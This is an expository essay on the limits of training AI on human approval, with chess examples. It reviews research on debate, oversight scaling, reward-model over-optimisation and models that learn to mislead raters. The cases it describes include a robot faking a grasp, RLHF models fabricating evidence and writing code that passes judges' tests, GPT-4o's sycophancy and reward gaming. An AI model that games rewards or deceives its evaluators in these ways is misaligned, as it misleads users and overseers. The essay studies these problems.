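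Having an opponent argue the other side helps limit how often an adviser misleads people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among participants with mainstream prior views, 8.6% switched from a correct judgement to an incorrect one after a debate, compared with 22.9% after hearing a single adviser. The single adviser also more often left people still wrong but more confident.

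A study from October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, measured people's accuracy before and after:

| What the judges heard | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |

The first gain is large, but the judges started from a lower level than those with a single adviser and were still wrong more than 40% of the time. The study describes the second row as evidence that the benefit carries over to related subtopics, but that change has a p-value of 1.0 and could easily be chance.

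One paper's title reports no improvement from debate among weaker AI judges, while *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports the opposite. The second paper is closer to approval training because its judges use debate to label rewards for a stronger model's answers. This disagreement makes it risky to predict how human raters will do from experiments that use a weak model in their place.

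That caution applies to *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, in which Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes as models improve. All the debaters and judges were language models. Each model got one Elo rating for how well it judged debates and another for how well it argued in them, and the researchers compared both ratings with its general ability. On their main set of questions, more capable models were better judges but no better at defeating a judge. On another set, ability made little difference to either rating.

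Engels and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which then oversaw the next. Every step has to succeed, so four steps that each work 85% of the time would all succeed only 52% of the time. For debate, they estimated a success rate of 51.7% across a gap of 400 points in general ability, and a lower rate for stronger systems. Their estimates for the other three oversight games they studied were only 9% to 14%. The debate estimate assumes that the debaters oppose each other, but two capable debaters might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

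*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant's side was assigned at random. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. When the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable, as in some mathematics and coding tasks, debate had mixed results against the judge answering alone. A chess rater is in this last situation, because they can see the whole position but lack the skill to understand it.

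### Models that imitate raters

Even a rater with excellent tools has little time, so a designer can have a model imitate the raters. Reward models do this, and newer versions use a language model that needs only a few examples. Nie, Badrinath and colleagues (2026) built eight such judges to compare two systems that recommend puzzles to chess learners (*Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning*).

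Eight strong players took part, rated between 1990 and 2576 and including two grandmasters. Each spent about an hour and a half trying to solve 30 puzzles and scoring them for qualities such as fun, difficulty and how much calculation they required.

Nie and colleagues then used a language model to imitate each player. Each prompt included the player's rating and any title, the rating guidelines, and some of the ratings that player had given to puzzles. Everyone had rated the same twelve puzzles. Six of these supplied the possible examples for the prompts, and the researchers used the other six to choose the best prompt. The imitations judged recommendations for 200 users. They rated the new system's puzzles about five points higher for fun on a 100-point scale, but their ratings showed no clear difference in overall quality. Nie and colleagues call these findings preliminary because the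 imitations had so few expert ratings to learn from.

These judges rated puzzles as teaching material, so they say little about whether such a model could recognise a strong move. But their limits would be the same in approval training. Suppose a rater's scores are never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, and the imitation never differs from the rater by more than $\delta$. Its scores can then be wrong by up to $\varepsilon + \delta$, and by the earlier argument an agent trained on it could lose up to

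$$2(\varepsilon + \delta)$$

on a decision. As with pooling, imitation can smooth out random slips but not consistent errors, however many judgements it supplies.

The language model gets only a handful of examples, so much of its chess knowledge must also come from its earlier training. Telling it that it is a grandmaster rated 2576 doesn't give it a grandmaster's judgement. If it contains chess knowledge that the expert lacks, that knowledge came from somewhere other than the expert's approval.

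### Raters who learn from the agent

The experts' own judgement can improve. Tesauro wrote in 1995 that over the previous 20 years, experts in Othello and backgammon had substantially revised how they evaluated positions and had come to reject beliefs that nearly all of them once held. TD-Gammon contributed to this. After its rollouts favoured the strange way of playing 4-4 that Sylvester and the commentators had passed over, experts began to see the 17 point as a much better defensive position than most had realised. A rater who had learned this would approve plays they would have rejected a few years earlier.

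People might learn such lessons faster if researchers could extract them directly from a program. Nie and colleagues credit Schut and colleagues, among others, with pioneering efforts to uncover the chess knowledge that programs such as AlphaZero have learned. If raters could learn it too and apply it to new positions, their recognition skill would rise, and so would the limit on an agent trained on their approval.

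But TD-Gammon and AlphaZero learned from the results of games. They could surprise experts because nobody had penalised them for moves that experts disliked. An agent trained on approval has much less to teach. In the three-move example, it would repeatedly show its rater the pawn push, and the rater might learn to find the push unaided. That would raise the rater's playing skill from 0.52 to 0.55, but it wouldn't raise the agent's limit, because the rater already preferred the push on sight. The rater would have to see the sacrifice succeed to learn about it, and training has taught the agent not to play it.

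A designer could make the agent try some rejected moves and let the rater follow those games to the end. The rater's next judgements would reflect how they turned out. This is a workable way to raise the ceiling, but the new information comes from the results of those games.

Revising raters' principles may also be slow. Backgammon experts took about three years to give up the slot after Robertie published TD-Gammon's analysis, whereas AlphaGo Zero took about three days to surpass the program that beat Lee Sedol. If every improvement in the agent had to wait for its raters to revise a principle, training could go no faster than those revisions. The raters would also have to learn from one another's mistakes in interpreting the agent's games.

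Raters can avoid the wait by deferring to a program they trust. Tesauro reports that most experts were willing to accept TD-Gammon's 4-4 play as correct because they regarded its rollouts as the most reliable analysis available. Such deference can be sensible, but the agent then learns from the program's evaluation rather than the raters' own.

Suppose a rater's approval is a weighted average of personal opinion and the score from an accurate engine, which gets weight $w$. In the three-move example, the rater puts the push 0.10 above the sacrifice, while the engine puts the sacrifice 0.05 above the push. The rater will approve the sacrifice only if

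$$0.05\,w > 0.10\,(1 - w), \qquad \text{or} \qquad w > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

So the rater has to trust the engine twice as much as their own judgment before the agent can learn the best move. A designer who cares only about winning could then save the rater's time by rewarding the agent directly with the engine's score, as the Stockfish and KataGo experiments did.

To test whether a rater has learned from the engine or merely follows it, a designer could take the engine away and ask the rater to judge new positions. If the rater now values the 17 point correctly in positions the engine never evaluated, the rater's own recognition skill has risen. If the old preferences return, the rater was relying on the engine's evaluations, and the engine's skill was the limit on the agent.

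## When does an agent learn moves that only look strong?

Tools and search can raise the limit that raters place on an agent, but training on approval can also leave an agent weaker than its raters. In the three-move example, the rater overrated a flashy check on seeing it but would never have thought of playing it, so only the agent played it. Training makes such cases likely because it searches many moves for the one with the highest score, and a move that the rater overrates is more likely to score highest.

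### The best-looking of a hundred moves

Suppose a rater's score $j$ for a move is its true quality $q$ plus an error $e$. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent tries 100 moves and keeps the one with the highest score.

The best of 100 draws from such a distribution averages 2.51. Scores spread more widely than quality does, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the winning score averages $2.51 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 3.55$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of a score is real. With averages of 0 it becomes

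$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid j] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\; j$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of quality and error. Here they are equal, so half of the winning score is quality and half is luck. The agent's move has an average quality of 1.77, while a perfect judge would have picked one of 2.51.

| Moves tried | Winning score | Its true quality | Quality a perfect judge would get |
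|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The agent improves as it tries more moves, but its score rises twice as fast as the quality of its moves, so anyone who watches only the scores will overestimate the improvement. A rater who usually plays moves of quality 2.0 would be better than the agent that tries 100 moves and worse than the one that tries 10,000. As Gao and colleagues point out, if errors of this kind were the only problem, a higher score would always mean higher quality on average. An agent that gets worse as its score rises must be exploiting errors of another kind.

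### When more selection stops helping

Much depends on how common huge errors are. They are extremely rare under a normal distribution but only uncommon under a heavy-tailed one. If the chance of an error greater than $x$ is $1/x^2$, we should expect about one error above 10 among 100 moves, and about one above 100 among 10,000 moves. Going from 100 to 10,000 moves raises the best available quality only from 2.51 to 3.85. The highest-rated move is therefore nearly always the one with the largest error, and because errors are independent of quality, it is on average no better than a move picked at random.

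Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. They also prove that if errors are independent of quality and have a thin enough tail, as in the normal distribution, selecting harder raises quality without limit. The second result assumes quality has no upper limit, but a player's chance of winning can't exceed 1.

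To see what an upper limit changes, suppose one move in ten keeps a winning position, with quality 1, and the other nine throw the win away, with quality 0. If $f$ is the probability density of the errors, the odds that a move with score $s$ keeps the win are

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{f(s-1)}{f(s)}$$

| Score | Normal errors | Errors that exceed $x$ with chance $e^{-x}$ | Errors that exceed $x$ with chance $1/x^2$ |
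|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 23% | 27% |
| 5 | 91% | 23% | 18% |
| 10 | over 99% | 23% | 13% |

With normal errors, a high enough score makes the win almost certain. In the middle column, a higher score gives no more information about the move. With heavy-tailed errors, pursuing higher scores brings the agent back towards the 10% it would get by moving at random. A competent rater playing alone would do far better.

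Designers usually try to limit the damage by penalising an agent for drifting away from the policy it started with. They measure the drift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

which is 0 if the new policy $\pi$ matches the original policy $\pi_0$ and grows as $\pi$ favours moves that were unlikely under $\pi_0$. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Imagine an agent that plays as before except in one decision out of 1,000, where it picks a move that the reward model absurdly scores at 5,000. That adds 5 to its average reward. So does a move scored at 5 million that it picks once in a million decisions, and this second agent behaves even more like the original. The divergence can shrink towards zero while the reward stays high and the play gets no better.

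Existing reward models don't seem to be this bad. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open models gave to tens of thousands of texts, and most of the distributions looked close to normal. They also searched for texts with extremely high scores, but the highest scores they found were modest, and the original policy would almost never have written those texts. They didn't search every possible text, and they think the errors probably aren't independent of quality.

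Errors that depend on quality can do harm even without heavy tails. In a case adapted from one of theirs, quality is normal as before. The rater scores very good and very bad moves perfectly but is erratic about ordinary ones, those with quality between −1 and 1. Errors on ordinary moves average 0 and have a standard deviation of 2. A move with a score of 2 has an average quality of about 0.9. A move with a score of 5 has an average quality of only about 0.3, because it is nearly 5,000 times as likely to be an ordinary move with a lucky score as a superb one. Although the rater has no bias at any level of quality, an agent that pushes the score from 2 to 5 plays worse.

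### Reward models pushed too far

Gao and colleagues measured this fall, which they call over-optimisation, in language models. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of them. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and scored those answers with the large one.

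They optimised in two ways. One was to train the language model by reinforcement learning. The other was to generate $n$ answers and keep the one that the small model liked best. In both cases the true score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the true score:

$$R_{\text{best of }n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

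Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ is how strongly the reward model's faults then reduce it. Picking the best of $n$ answers produces a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the true score is 0.83 for the best of 10 answers, peaks at 1.00 for the best of about 150, and drops to 0.66 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues fitted their curve to data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the score at 60,000.

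"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes most of the fall to answers unlike any the reward model had seen in training. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model will keep rewarding length even when the extra words no longer help. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, which means a slower fall. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A KL penalty only made training stop earlier on the same curve.

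The problem also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same kind of curve fits methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons.

More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the benefit depends on the number of comparisons. They again used a large model as the truth and bought up to 300,000 comparisons from it. The best achievable gain grew roughly as

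$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed divergence. If the gain is proportional to this, going from the 100,000 comparisons in Karpathy's thought experiment to a million would raise it by about 10%. The formula also suggests when to stop: a designer who lets $K$ grow much beyond $\log M$ gets nothing more from the ratings and risks over-optimisation. For their smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as its square root, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The pattern survived when noise reversed a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues compare the whole process to choosing among random draws from a normal distribution using noisy comparisons, which is close to the example of the hundred moves.

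These experiments measure how far an agent can exploit a flawed copy of its raters. They could not show what happens when the raters themselves are wrong, because the large model's ratings were correct by definition. An agent that fools the raters themselves is harder to catch, because nobody watching it will object.

### Fooling the people who judge

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues' method was supposed to teach a robot to grasp an object, with people judging its attempts on video. According to OpenAI, the robot instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This was presumably much easier than grasping, and from that angle it earned the same approval. The robot didn't need any intent to deceive. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick lines to the scene to make depth visible. OpenAI acknowledged that the method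 is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look correct".

Anyone who walked round the robot would have seen the trick. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for a trick that careful people would miss. They trained language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes for each program, and were paid more when they judged correctly. The 35 judges of answers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the ten judges of programs were students with experience in the programming language.

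| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from general chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

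The outputs were correct hardly more often than before. In the first row, the judges' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually check for. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, the models did better at the tasks and misled people far less.

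If these results hold, a rater's recognition skill isn't fixed. Training steers the agent towards the moves that raters judge least accurately, so a designer who estimates the rater's largest error (the $\varepsilon$ in the earlier error bound) from ordinary moves will underestimate it.

But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and concluded that major bugs may account for much of the result. The software cut off long inputs, so the model often couldn't see the text it needed to answer correctly, and becoming more persuasive was almost the only way left to earn reward. When they fixed the bugs in one of the three set-ups, which used general chatbot ratings, they found no evidence that the model learned to mislead, and training seemed to make its answers considerably more accurate. They didn't rerun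 the other two. They say they don't dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary approval training teaches models to mislead, and may be better evidence of what happens when an agent has no honest way to improve.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, is a less controlled example. The company released it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it said this reward had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. Some of OpenAI's testers had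 felt the model was slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but users in a trial had liked it, and the company released it.

A thumbs-up on a reply is prejudgement, since the user gives it before finding out whether the advice was any good. After an update that added this signal, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Having many raters didn't help, because a great many people enjoy flattery and their votes reinforced each other. The few testers with doubts were closer to the truth than the crowd. This is OpenAI's own account, though, and it doesn't show how much the new signal mattered compared with the update's other changes.

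### What would an agent paid for brilliance play?

Chess players annotate moves they especially admire with "!!" and call them brilliant. In *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024) collected 820 such moves from popular collections of annotated games on Lichess and trained a network to tell them from other annotated moves. The network's inputs came from two chess programs, Leela Chess Zero, which is far stronger than any human, and Maia, which imitates human players and plays at a rating of about 1900.

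The network was right 79% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%. A simpler predictor that knew only Leela's estimate of the winning chances before and after the move was right 61% of the time, so players admire something besides strength. Part of it seems to be surprise. Brilliant moves tended to look poor when the programs had searched only ten positions, but better than other moves when they had searched many more. When Zaidi and Guerzhoy changed Maia's evaluation of a move to a certain loss, and nothing else, the network's brilliance rating for the move rose by an average of 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1.

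Most of these moves were good, which is reassuring, but the people who marked them were anonymous users of unknown strength. They were commenting on existing games, so they could usually see the outcome and may have consulted a chess program. By contrast, a rater who sees a surprising sacrifice in the middle of a game has to guess whether it is brilliant or a blunder.

Suppose a designer rewarded an agent with this network's score. On balanced test data, the network correctly flagged 71% of brilliant moves and wrongly flagged 15% of the others. Brilliant moves are much rarer in real games. If they make up one move in 500, then 5,000 moves contain ten of them. At the same error rates, the network would flag about seven of those ten, along with about 750 ordinary moves. Fewer than 1% of the rewarded moves would be ones that players call brilliant, and the agent would learn to produce whatever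 the other 99% have in common.

An agent rewarded for brilliant moves could choose weaker ones even if the detector of brilliance were perfect. Zaidi and Guerzhoy started from the idea that a move isn't brilliant if many others also win. If a simple exchange wins 95% of the time and a queen sacrifice wins 80%, players would be more impressed by the sacrifice, so the agent would choose it. It would earn even more reward by avoiding comfortable positions and seeking ones where only a single hidden move saves the game. It would also have no reason to finish a won game while it could still play more brilliant moves. Chess.com's own label has a similar weakness if, as Zaidi and Guerzhoy describe it, the site calls good piece sacrifices brilliant, because a player who is far enough ahead can give away a knight and still be winning.

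### Who punishes a showy move?

In a real game, the opponent punishes a move that only looks strong. A player who gives the flashy check loses 70% of the time, because opponents are trying to win and they find and play the refutation. An agent trained on results is penalized for each of those losses, and after enough games it stops giving the check. If the reward comes only from raters who don't see the result, the opponent may still play the refutation, but whether that lowers the agent's reward depends on what the raters are judging.

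Suppose raters score positions, and training adds up the scores from all of the agent's turns. The check scores 0.65, which is 0.07 more than the pawn push. But if the opponent's reply leaves a position that the rater scores at 0.30, when the push would have led to one at 0.55, the agent loses 0.25 on the next turn alone. The check therefore lowers the agent's total score, as long as the rater can see that the later position is bad.

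If the raters instead compare each move with the alternatives in the same position, as Tesauro did in backgammon, some move will look better than the rest even in a lost position. The agent can play the flashy check, end up in a hopeless position, and still receive full approval on every turn until checkmate by choosing the most attractive move available. A training method like MONA, which counts only the current step's reward, would ignore the later harm in either case.

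The opponent also has to be trained to win. Programs usually train by playing against copies of themselves, so if one is trained for approval, the other is too, and neither is rewarded for refuting a move unless the raters like the refutation. Crude bluffs should still fail, because a reply that captures a queen will probably please the raters. But a quiet defensive move that leaves an attack without a target may please none of them. The two programs could then go on exchanging unsound attacks and dull replies, with neither learning that the attacks don't work.

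### What pooling, search, tools and fresh ratings change

Pooling helps with random errors. If $k$ raters with independent errors score each of the 100 moves and the agent uses the average, the quality of its choice becomes

$$\frac{2.51}{\sqrt{1 + 1/k}}$$

which is 1.77 for one rater, 2.24 for four and close to 2.51 for a hundred. If the raters share half of the variance in their errors, the result never exceeds 2.05. Designers can also pool reward models. Christiano and colleagues averaged several networks trained on different samples of the same ratings, and Aouad and colleagues cite later work in which such ensembles reduced over-optimisation. Networks that learn from the same people can correct each other's copying errors, but all of them will inherit whatever the people got wrong.

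Search tests a move against an opponent's best replies, which approval training may not do. A program that looks two moves ahead will find the reply that refutes a flashy check without a rater pointing it out, provided the rater can tell how bad the resulting position is. But without an opponent, searching more is like picking the highest-rated of 60,000 answers instead of the highest-rated of 150.

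Tools give raters better evidence, but an agent can learn to get past them. Wen and colleagues' judges could write tests and run the programs. They spent slightly longer on the model's programs after training and wrote slightly more tests, but made more mistakes. The trained model's incorrect programs often passed every test the judges wrote. The researchers had found in advance that people write simple tests and had rewarded the model for passing such tests, so it learned to write programs with errors that simple tests miss. A tool that targets the agent's particular faults should be harder to get past, which is the hope behind debate. The white lines in the robot's scene worked because they showed raters exactly what they had been unable to see.

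Fresh ratings of the agent's own moves are the standard remedy for an outdated reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that each new round of ratings resets the decline. Splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds then adds

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

to the final true score. Four rounds add $1.39\,\beta d$, and it takes sixteen to double that. They didn't test this, and they expect it to break down when the rounds become very short. The formula also leaves $\alpha$ unchanged, so the agent still wastes part of its effort on random errors.

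New ratings don't help if the raters make the same mistake again. Raters who are fooled when the robot's hand blocks their view of the object will be fooled again, and each round of training will make the trick more reliable. To correct the mistake, they need new information, such as another camera angle, a refutation of the move or the end of the game.

### Results can be gamed as well

Outside board games, an outcome reward is usually only a measure of what the designer wants, and agents exploit measures too. Kwa and colleagues describe an agent that earned a high score in a racing video game without completing the course. Wen and colleagues describe what seems to be the same case, a boat that went in circles hitting the same target. The reward came from the game's points rather than a rater's judgment, and the designers had assumed that earning points would mean racing.

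In the programming part of Wen and colleagues' experiment, the reward came from running programs on two tests, not from human opinion, although the researchers chose the tests to resemble human judgement. On one problem, training produced a program that looked better to the judges but worked less well. It passed every test the judges wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's program was also wrong, but it passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and failed the first test a judge tried.

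When the reward required a program to pass all of the benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem, the model wrote correct programs more often. An outcome reward is therefore harder to game when it covers more of the ways to fail. No list of tests covers every way that a program used by thousands of people can fail. In chess, by contrast, a program rewarded for checkmate can earn the reward only by winning the game.
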